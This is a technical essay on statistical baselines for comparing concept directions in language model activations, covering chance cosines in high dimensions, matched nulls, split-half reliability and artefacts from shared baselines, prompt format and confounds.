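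This concentration explains why so many nearly perpendicular directions fit into one space. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but a small tolerance raises the number enormously. The chance that a random pair has a cosine beyond $\pm t$ is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs that break the tolerance stays below 1 as long as

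$$N < e^{dt^2/4}.$$

At width 4,096, this allows about 28,000 random directions if we tolerate cosines up to 0.1, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ if we tolerate 0.2. Even more directions fit if we place them carefully instead of drawing them at random. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a theorem by Frankl and Maehara showing that a 100-dimensional space can hold at least 12,713,167 lines, all at least 60 degrees apart.

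Two directions can be nearly orthogonal and still be related. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of 87.7 degrees, and steering along one of the two directions would barely move the activation along the other. But at width 5,120, that cosine is 2.9 standard deviations from zero, and only about one random pair in 240 has a cosine at least that far from zero.

A cosine near zero also isn't evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts, because almost any two vectors would give the same result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this objection to published findings that categorical and hierarchical concepts are orthogonal, calling those findings trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

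### Searching for the largest cosine

These figures apply to a single comparison that the researcher chose in advance. Someone who computes many cosines and reports the largest needs a stricter standard. Among 1,000 random directions there are 499,500 pairs, and at width 4,096 the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, is typically about 0.075, nearly five standard deviations from zero. For $M$ comparisons, a slightly high rule of thumb is

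$$\max|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}},$$

which gives 0.08 here. Cai and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of the extreme angles for anyone who needs more precision. The maximum grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Searching 2.1 million autoencoder features, as many as Wang and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o, for the best match to one direction would also give about 0.08 at this width.

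The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. At width 4,096 and a 5% rate, a cosine has to exceed 0.031 for one planned comparison, 0.049 for a search over 32 layers, and 0.083 for all pairs among 1,000 directions. The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons are related. Comparisons at neighbouring layers are related because the residual stream carries much the same vector from one layer to the next.

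A more exact remedy is to run the same search on the null and compare the two maxima. Feucht and colleagues did this for 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. For each neuron, they found the plane that best matched its output, among planes that track a sum through repeating cycles of every length from 2 to 150. They then ran the same search for all the neurons in that layer's MLP and used the average best match as the baseline. Matching each neuron to one random plane would have set the baseline too low.

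Choosing the layer, the token position or the subset of prompts after seeing the cosines is also a search, so the number of comparisons should include every option the researcher tried.

### Random subspaces

For two random subspaces with $m$ and $n$ dimensions, the expected overlap score follows from the matrix $M = A^{\top}B$ of cosines between their basis vectors. Each of its $mn$ entries has an expected square of $1/d$, so the squares add up to $mn/d$ on average. Dividing by the smaller rank gives

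$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{\max(m,n)}{d}.$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses this null for its four-dimensional subspaces, with an expected score of $4/5120$, or 0.00078. For two 100-dimensional subspaces at width 4,096, the expected score is 0.024. The score varies little between random pairs because it averages over thousands of entries. Its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2mn}/(d\min(m,n))$, or 0.0003 here, so a score of 0.03 would be more than 15 standard deviations above chance but still tiny.

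The largest cosine is a different matter, because finding the first principal angle is itself a search over all pairs of directions in the two subspaces. The entries of $M$ behave almost like independent normal variables with variance $1/d$, and the largest singular value of such a matrix is about

$$\cos\theta_1 \approx \frac{\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For the two 100-dimensional subspaces this is $20/64$, or 0.31, which corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees. A cosine of 0.31 would be 20 standard deviations from zero for two directions chosen in advance, but chance alone produces it between the closest directions of two 100-dimensional subspaces. The smallest angle can therefore make unrelated subspaces look related, even though their overlap score is only 0.024.

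The same caution applies when comparing a single direction with a subspace. In a $d$-dimensional space, a random direction has an expected squared cosine of $n/d$ with an $n$-dimensional subspace, so at width 4,096 its cosine with a 100-dimensional subspace is around 0.16.

The table collects the uniform null's values for the three widths.

| Quantity under the uniform null | Width 3,584 | Width 4,096 | Width 5,120 |
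|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a cosine | 0.0167 | 0.0156 | 0.0140 |
| Range that contains 95% of cosines | ±0.033 | ±0.031 | ±0.027 |
| Largest cosine among 1,000 directions, ignoring sign | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Expected overlap score, two 16-dimensional subspaces | 0.0045 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| Expected overlap score, two 100-dimensional subspaces | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Largest cosine between two 100-dimensional subspaces | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

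The formula for the largest cosine gives slightly high values, especially at low ranks. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the exact distribution of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two random subspaces, which is the Jacobi ensemble, a standard distribution in random matrix theory. The squared canonical correlations between two independent sets of normal data follow the same distribution, and *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) notes that this distribution reduces to a Beta distribution when each set has one variable. In practice, it is easier to simulate the values by filling a $d \times m$ and a $d \times n$ matrix with independent normal numbers, computing the principal angles between their column spaces, and repeating this a few hundred times.

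### Why the uniform null is too easy to beat

The uniform null assumes that directions spread evenly over the whole activation space. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and concept directions computed from them inherit this unevenness. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions, two unrelated concept directions would behave like random vectors in 50 dimensions, however wide the model is.

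To make this exact, let $a$ and $c$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. Their inner product has mean zero and variance $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each vector has an expected squared length of $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{standard deviation of the cosine} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(S)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

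Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $S$, the variances along its principal components, and PR is the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) describes PR as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals $d$ when the activations vary equally in every direction and 1 when they vary along a single line.

With a participation ratio of 50, the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.14. At width 3,584, a cosine of 0.28 is 17 standard deviations from zero under the uniform null but only 2 under this one, where about one unrelated pair in twenty would have a cosine at least that far from zero.

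Collecting more examples doesn't narrow the spread of cosines that chance produces. If a researcher splits one pool of activations at random into sets of $p$ and $q$ examples, the difference in means has covariance $(1/p + 1/q)S$. A larger sample makes this vector shorter, but the spread of cosines between such vectors depends on PR, which is unaffected by scale.

The formula gives an average over directions. For one fixed unit vector $v$, the standard deviation of its cosine with random vectors of covariance $S$ is approximately

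$$\sqrt{\frac{v^{\top}S\,v}{\mathrm{tr}(S)}},$$

the square root of the share of the variance that lies along $v$. This share can differ greatly from one direction to another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports it for truth directions at layer 25 on seven tasks, and the values run from 0.49% to 29.3%. The chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.07 in the lowest case and 0.54 in the highest. Part of the variance along a truth direction comes from the difference between true and false statements itself, so the higher figure overstates the effect of unrelated variation. Even so, a single threshold would not suit both cases.

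Both formulas use a typical length in place of each random vector's actual length. This approximation is inaccurate when one or two components dominate, so simulation is safer in that case.

### How concentrated are real activations?

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. If the first component holds a share $w$ of the variance, then PR lies between $1/w$ and $1/w^2$, so in these layers it was between 1 and about 2. Random vectors with such a covariance would commonly have cosines above $0.5$ or below $-0.5$.

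Sometimes the concentration comes almost entirely from the first token of the text. Leaving that token out reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, which puts PR between 33 and 1,111. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports a PR of 17.9 for hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which is 200 times smaller than the model's width but far above the value near 1 implied by Delisle and Tan's 99.7%. PR therefore depends on the tokens and texts as well as the model, so a value from one paper can't be applied to another paper's directions.

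Massive activations matter less for a difference in means than one might expect from these numbers. They are often nearly the same for every input, so subtracting one average from the other at a fixed token position should largely cancel them. They may not cancel if the averages cover whole texts of different lengths, because the first token then has more weight in the shorter texts.

Other measurements also give a low effective dimension. Oskin trained 12-layer models of width 768 and found a PR of roughly 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last one. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.32 and at most 0.12, against 0.036 under the uniform null. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the main differences between prompts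 had a single-digit effective dimension in every model, which did not grow with width. These low values are partly a result of Guda's method, which caps the rank of this part of the activations at 12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has no such cap, and its variance shares imply a PR of at most 74 on all seven tasks and at most 13 on five of them.

The cosines expected under the uniform null shrink as models get wider, but the participation ratio (PR) on a narrow set of prompts may hardly change. If so, a cosine of 0.1 seems more impressive in a wider model but is no less likely to arise by chance.

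The vectors that a single layer adds to the residual stream are less concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that 500 to 800 components accounted for 80% of the variance in these vectors. Their paper, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, tested whether each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, which would make the cosine between the two layers' contributions negative. As a baseline, they paired one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These cosines had a mean of -0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the uniform value. A cosine of -0.1 is therefore six standard deviations from the mean under the uniform null, but three under theirs. The average cosine at the same token was about -0.2, still clearly beyond chance.

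### Shuffled labels

A matched null replaces the formula with actual directions extracted from the same model by the same procedure. Shuffling the labels is the easiest way to make one:

1. Keep the examples, the layer, the token position and the extraction method.
2. Pool the two sets of examples and assign the labels at random. For matched pairs, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members.
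3. Extract a direction from the relabelled data, repeating any selection of layers or candidates that the original procedure included.
4. Compute its cosine with the other concept's direction.
5. Repeat $B$ times and count how many of these cosines are at least as large, ignoring sign, as the real one. If there are $r$ of them, the p-value is $(r+1)/(B+1)$.

The number of random draws limits how small a p-value the test can produce and how precisely it can estimate a threshold. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used shuffled labels to check whether steering effects were specific to the intended direction, with 20 random directions per null. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/21$, or 0.048, and the estimate of the 97.5th percentile, which the paper used as its threshold, is rough. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) started with 100 draws in *SteerCheck*. After they corrected for three nulls,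 the smallest possible p-value was $3/101$, or 0.03, which was above their 1% standard, so they raised the number of draws to 320.

Luo and colleagues also show how much the choice of null matters. They extracted a direction from 128 matched pairs at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, meant to make the model less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They then measured its cosine with random directions of three kinds:

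| Random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.014 | 0% |
| Uniform within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Extracted from the same pairs with random swaps | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The value for the eight principal components is close to $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, which a vector lying entirely inside the subspace they span would give. So about nine tenths of the direction's squared length must lie in that subspace, which has eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

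The still larger value for swapped pairs has another cause. If the difference within each pair has a large component along the average difference, random swaps make these components partly cancel, but they leave a remainder. Everything else in the differences partly cancels as well. Both remainders shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows, so the cosine between the shuffled direction and the original does not shrink. Its standard deviation is approximately

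$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i^{\top}u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, $u$ is the unit vector along the average difference, and rms is the root mean square. In this case $A$ was 0.61, so about 37% of the squared length of the pair differences lay along $u$. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from the Qwen family, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

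A shuffled null can therefore be too strict. If a persona direction really does overlap with a refusal direction, many of the shuffled persona directions will overlap with refusal too, because they keep much of the original persona axis, with a random sign. The real overlap then widens the null distribution it is tested against. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines between the shuffled directions and the original. Another option is to subtract the average difference from every pair before swapping, which leaves only the variation around that average. The test then compares the real cosine with sampling noise alone, which is a weaker standard.

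### Unrelated contrasts

Shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, including differences caused by the extraction procedure. Suppose a researcher finds a toxicity direction and a misalignment direction, each by giving the model two opposing instructions. The directions may be similar because both reflect how the model responds to strongly worded instructions. Shuffling would remove this effect from the null distribution but not from the real cosine, so the cosine could look significant even if the two concepts were unrelated.

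Comparing against directions for unrelated concepts accounts for similarity that the procedure itself produces. The researcher chooses several dozen contrasts that have nothing to do with either concept, such as formal and informal writing, past and present tense, or cooking and gardening. Each contrast goes through the same procedure, with the same instruction format, number of examples, filters and token positions. The cosines between these directions and the concept direction form the null distribution. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.3 and unrelated contrasts typically reach 0.25, the procedure explains most of the similarity.

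It is hard to decide which contrasts are unrelated. Formality may well be related to toxicity, but leaving out every contrast that gives a high cosine would make the null distribution artificially narrow. Researchers should fix the list of contrasts before computing any cosines. The list also needs to be long, because ten contrasts are too few to estimate how large a one-in-a-hundred cosine would be.

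### Covariance-matched random vectors

When new contrasts would be too expensive, a researcher can draw random vectors that have the same covariance as the activations. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, sets out such a method for word vectors. It fits a normal distribution to the data's mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, factors $S$ as $LL^{\top}$, and draws

$$z = \mu + L\varepsilon,$$

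where $\varepsilon$ has independent standard normal entries. For concept directions, which are differences, $\mu$ should be zero. Multiplying each centred activation by its own random normal number and adding them up gives vectors with the right covariance, up to scale, without the need for a factorisation.

Quigley checks each null by comparing its PR with that of the data. If the two differ by more than three standard deviations, the null has failed to reproduce the covariance, and any result based on it will be biased. This is likely when there are few examples. With 128 activations, the estimated PR cannot exceed 127 even if the true value is in the thousands, so the null will be too wide. When there are fewer than twice as many examples as dimensions (fewer than 8,192 at width 4,096), Quigley blends the estimated covariance with an even spread in all directions, which can make the null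 too narrow instead.

Earlier researchers had treated a low value of one geometric statistic as a sign that word vectors have a tree-like structure, but the measured value was within two standard deviations of the null's mean. Other statistics differed from the null by a wide margin, including the local dimension, which was low.

Quigley reports each result both in its original units and in standard deviations of the null, with three standard deviations as a conventional threshold. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) similarly divides each cosine between text and image steering vectors by the standard deviation of a baseline. The original units still matter because a negligible cosine can equal many standard deviations when the null is narrow.

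Covariance matching also works for subspaces, and it can make a low overlap informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) compared ten-dimensional subspaces of brain activity that represented a person's own position and that of their prey in a game. It used an alignment index from *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016), and computed the same index for 1,000 random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the combined activity. The p-value was the share of random subspaces with a lower alignment than the real ones. Under the uniform null, unrelated subspaces are expected to have a low overlap. But when activity is concentrated in a few dimensions, unrelated subspaces overlap substantially, so two subspaces that hardly overlap are further apart than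 expected by chance.

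## How does the way a direction is estimated change its angle to others?

Researchers compare estimates of concept directions, so a cosine far outside the null distribution can still misrepresent how two concepts relate. Each estimate depends on the sample of examples, baseline, prompt format, extraction method, layer and token position. Random error, which shrinks with more examples, makes related directions look less alike than they are. An error shared by both estimates can make unrelated directions look similar, and collecting more examples does not reduce it.

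### Sampling noise

Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors that a method would give with unlimited data, and let the estimates from actual samples be

$$\hat a = a + e_a, \qquad \hat b = b + e_b.$$

If the errors average to zero and are independent of each other, they add nothing to the expected inner product, but they do make the vectors longer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat a^{\top}\hat b] = a^{\top}b, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat a\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_a\rVert^2.$$

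The reliability of $\hat a$ is the share of its expected squared length that is not error:

$$R_a = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_a\rVert^2}.$$

Dividing the inner product by the two lengths then gives

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_a R_b}.$$

If the true cosine is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed cosine is about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.44. A researcher would conclude that 19% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, when the true share is 64%.

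The approximation works well when the errors spread over many dimensions, because inner products then stay close to their expected values. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the equivalent correction for correlations between two observers' decisions, which also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the signals and with each other.

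### Estimating reliability from split halves

If $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are independent estimates of the same direction, the true cosine is 1 and the formula gives $R$. Reliability is therefore the cosine that a researcher would expect after repeating the extraction with new examples. Without a second sample, one can split the first:

1. Divide the examples at random into two halves, keeping related examples (such as those on one topic) in the same half.
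2. Extract a direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two.
3. Repeat for many random divisions and average the cosines. Call the result $r$.
4. Convert $r$ to the reliability of the full sample.

The last step is necessary because a half-sample has twice the expected squared error. With $S$ for the squared length of the true vector and $N$ for the expected squared error of the full sample,

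$$r = \frac{S}{S + 2N}, \qquad R = \frac{S}{S + N} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores. The reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in the example correspond to half-sample cosines of 0.43 and 0.33.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied the method to sentiment directions in four models. For each language they used 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. Final-token activations gave half-sample cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. The lowest value corresponds to a reliability of 0.18, so that estimate's expected cosine with the true direction is 0.43. Yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, so above-chance accuracy doesn't guarantee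 a reproducible direction.

Estimation noise tends to shrink the cosine between two directions, so interpreting it requires knowing how reliably each direction was estimated. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compared a direction for false negatives with one for false positives, and judged their cosine against the agreement between two halves of the patients instead of against 1. That agreement is too low a ceiling for directions estimated from all the patients, so it is better to correct it first with the Spearman–Brown formula. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most steering vectors had half-sample cosines of at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotion and spatial relations had values as low as 0.45. The formula converts 0.45 to a reliability of 0.62, which would shrink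 a cosine with a perfectly measured direction by about a fifth.

High reliability can also show that a low value is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed models' accuracy on each question. The pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 for every model on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so noise could have reduced correlations between models by at most a quarter. The measured correlations were near zero, so the models were vulnerable on different questions.

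Split-half agreement is meaningful only if the two samples share no examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared directions from small subsets with a reference direction from 500 pairs that included each subset. For most of his 36 datasets, a subset of 100 pairs reached a cosine above 0.9. But the shared pairs contribute to that figure, and even if the pairs had no common direction, the expected cosine would be about $\sqrt{100/500}$, or 0.45. By the same arithmetic, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate samples of 100.

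Dividing an observed cosine by $\sqrt{R_aR_b}$ estimates the true one, but the estimate is unstable when the reliabilities are low. In the example, reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.5 would turn the observed 0.44 into an impossible 1.27. A result above 1 can also mean that the errors are not independent. Said and colleagues computed directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts and from the same texts after translation into English and back. All 15 cosines exceeded what the formula predicts for two noisy measurements of one direction, probably because both versions contained the same quirks of the original sentences.

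### A shared baseline

Researchers often collect one set of neutral examples and subtract its average from the averages for several concepts. The resulting directions share a component even if the concepts have nothing in common. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the mean activations for two concepts and $m_0$ the neutral mean, all measured from a common centre. Then

$$(m_1 - m_0)^{\top}(m_2 - m_0) = m_1^{\top}m_2 - m_1^{\top}m_0 - m_0^{\top}m_2 + \lVert m_0\rVert^2.$$

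If the three means are independent, the first three terms average to zero. If each mean has an expected squared length of $s^2$, the last term averages $s^2$, and each of the two directions has an expected squared length of $2s^2$. So

$$\cos \approx \frac{s^2}{2s^2} = 0.5.$$

Geometrically, three points that are equally far apart form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at the neutral corner is 60 degrees.

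The value of 0.5 depends on three assumptions: the means scatter independently, they scatter equally far, and they do so over enough dimensions for the inner products to stay near their averages. If the neutral mean has a different scatter, $s_0^2$, the expected cosine is about

$$\frac{s_0^2}{s^2 + s_0^2}.$$

When the scatter is only sampling noise, a larger neutral set solves most of the problem. With 100 examples of each concept and 1,000 neutral ones, the cosine falls to $100/1100$, or 0.09. But if the neutral examples differ systematically from both concept sets, for instance because they are all short questions and the concept examples are stories, adding more examples does not remove that difference. If the neutral mean is twice as far from the centre as the two concept means, the expected cosine is 0.8.

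The artefact can also be negative. If one direction is "persona minus neutral" and the other is "neutral minus refusal", the neutral mean has opposite signs in the two differences, so the expected cosine is -0.5.

Randomly dividing the neutral examples between the two concepts gives each its own baseline and removes the sampling error they would otherwise share. Removing a systematic difference as well requires neutral examples that match each concept's positive examples in everything except the concept. Matched pairs remove both kinds of error, provided that the two concepts use different pairs.

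Two other adjustments don't work. Subtracting an overall mean from every activation doesn't change the directions, because any constant cancels when one average is subtracted from another, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. Replacing the neutral mean with the average of all the concept means creates the opposite artefact, making the expected cosine between unrelated concepts negative. For $k$ such concepts it is $-1/(k-1)$, which is -0.5 for three.

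The same problem can inflate a reliability estimate. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) studied how altering a gene shifts the activity of cells. It split the treated cells into halves and measured each half's shift from the same control average. With equal numbers of control and treated cells, a gene with no effect would still have an expected cosine of 1/3 between the two shifts. The paper treats its cosines only as a check on sampling precision. A proper split-half test for concept directions has to divide the baseline examples too.

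### Format, style, length and topic

Suppose two perpendicular concept directions $a$ and $b$ both pick up the same unwanted vector $g$, from a difference in style for example, and $g$ is perpendicular to both. For $a$ and $b$ of equal length,

$$\cos(a+g,\; b+g) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

If $g$ is half as long as the concept vectors, the cosine is 0.2, which at width 4,096 is about 13 standard deviations from zero under the uniform null. If $g$ enters the two estimates with opposite signs, the cosine is -0.2. If $g$ enters only one estimate, it lowers the cosine between related directions, for example from a true value of 0.8 to 0.72.

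Text length is a common source of such a vector. Said and colleagues built a length direction by comparing message pairs above and below the median word count, then measured its cosine with the sentiment direction. In one model, with activations averaged over all tokens of the Yoruba messages, the layer with the most reproducible sentiment direction had a half-sample cosine of 0.943. But that direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, so the procedure had reliably found length instead of sentiment. Said and colleagues therefore accepted only layers where the cosine with length was below 0.15.

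A reliably estimated direction can still reflect a confound. Correcting for noise can make the error worse, because it increases the similarity caused by the confound along with the real similarity. Researchers should deal with confounds before they correct for noise.

In speech models, the speaker's voice can play the role of $g$. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from recordings of ten speakers. Estimating the directions from separate groups of speakers removed about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions, but the remaining similarity was still large. Across the two groups, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. If the surprise direction is about as reliable as the anger direction, the corrected cosine between the two emotions is $0.60/0.65$, or 0.92.

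The source of the text also affects the angle. Said and colleagues compared sentiment directions estimated from Hausa and Yoruba messages by native writers with directions estimated from translations of English messages. The median cosine was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations. Sampling noise is part of the reason these values are below 1, but the two sources also differed in content and style.

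In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a single component accounted for 68–97% of the variance among the differences in means for six supposedly different contrasts. Each contrast compared questions with different added sentences. For example, one contrast suggested either that the answer would be graded or that a friend was asking casually, and another suggested either that the task was safety-critical or that it was just for practice. The researchers interpret the component as a signal that the prompt has been modified, but such a signal should largely cancel because both sides of each contrast contained an added sentence. The component could instead reflect something like how formal or serious the prompt sounds.

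Similar confounds can easily arise with persona and refusal directions. If the model refuses more often on one side of a persona contrast, the persona direction will include a refuse-or-comply component, and removing that component could considerably change the angle between the two directions. To reduce confounds, researchers can match the two sets of examples within each contrast on length, topic and style, and use different topics and formats for the two concepts they compare. If both concepts have to use the same format, a matched null can account for the shared format.

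### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how much the prompt format alone changes a direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as preferring small immediate rewards, and extracted differences in means at layer 13 from 250 examples per dataset. The prompts varied in whether they already included the answer, whether they began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they included five worked examples. This gave seven usable combinations, because the eighth, with none of the three, would have made the positive and negative prompts identical.

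Directions extracted for the same behaviour from the same questions, but with different prompt types, had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise was not the main reason for this spread, since with 200 to 500 examples, the reported cosines between repeated extractions with one prompt type were above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 examples, the directions varied so much that noise hid the differences between prompt types.

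Much of the disagreement between the directions came from the token position. If the prompt included the answer, Braun recorded the activation at the answer token, where the model predicts what follows the answer. Otherwise he recorded it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer itself. He notes that these are different computations. The most similar directions, with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86, came from the three prompt types that included the answer along with an instruction, worked examples or both.

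Despite these differences, all seven prompt types steered the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations across datasets often above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and sometimes negative. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't show that they represent different behaviours, or that steering with them will have different average effects.

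The prompts with instructions also gave more stable directions, though these were not better at steering. When the prompts left out the answer, directions from just 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference for most datasets. This is probably because the same instruction appeared in every pair of a dataset, so its wording added a constant vector to every difference.

### Agreement among the training examples

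A direction is the average of many individual differences, and it represents them well only if they point roughly the same way. Braun measured this agreement with the mean cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. This reversal occurred on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. Datasets whose positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction were also easier to steer.

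Agreement determines reliability as well. Let $q$ be the share of the pair differences' mean squared length that the average difference accounts for. With $n$ independent pairs,

$$R = \frac{nq}{nq + 1 - q}.$$

In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the average difference, so $q$ was roughly 1/4. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long, so $q$ was below 1/16. The table gives the reliabilities that these two values of $q$ imply.

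| Number of pairs | Reliability if $q = 1/4$ | Reliability if $q = 1/16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Directions for behaviours that are hard to steer thus tend to be difficult to compare. If $q$ were 1/16 for two concepts with the same true direction, their estimated directions would have an expected cosine of only 0.40 with 10 pairs each.

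Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steering was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-})},$$

where $\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative examples. It had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model, and still had one of 0.74 after the authors controlled for either the layer or the dataset. The mean cosine that Braun used did nearly as well.

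To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations as sums of many overlapping features, one of which differed between the two sets. Since they knew the true direction, they could compute its cosine with the difference in means. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, but only -0.33 with the number of active features and almost none with how much the features overlapped. This suggests the SNR predicts steering because it measures how accurately the difference in means recovers the true direction.

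The theory of reliability leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ independent examples in each set, the expected squared error of $\mu$ is the denominator of the SNR divided by $n$, so

$$R \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n \times \mathrm{SNR}},$$

and the cosine with the true direction is about $\sqrt{R}$. With 400 examples in each set and an SNR of 0.01, for instance, $R$ is 0.75 and the cosine 0.87. However, the simulated background features had the same distribution in both sets, so they caused random error but no systematic bias. A confound such as length would raise the SNR while turning the estimate away from the true direction. The SNR is therefore a good warning of noise, but it can't certify that a direction represents the intended concept.

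### Probe weights and differences in means

The ideal probe weights, $w = \Sigma^{-1}m$, depend on the covariance $\Sigma$ within the classes as well as on the difference in means $m$. Take two concepts with $m_a = (1, 0)$ and $m_b = (0, 1)$, and let the noise in the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_a \propto (1, -0.8), \qquad w_b \propto (-0.8, 1).$$

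The differences in means are perpendicular, but the cosine between the probe weights is $-1.6/1.64$, or -0.98, because both coordinates contain much of the same noise. A probe for the first concept can cancel most of it by subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first, and a probe for the second concept can subtract 0.8 times the first coordinate from the second. Both cosines are correct, and more data would not remove the difference between them.

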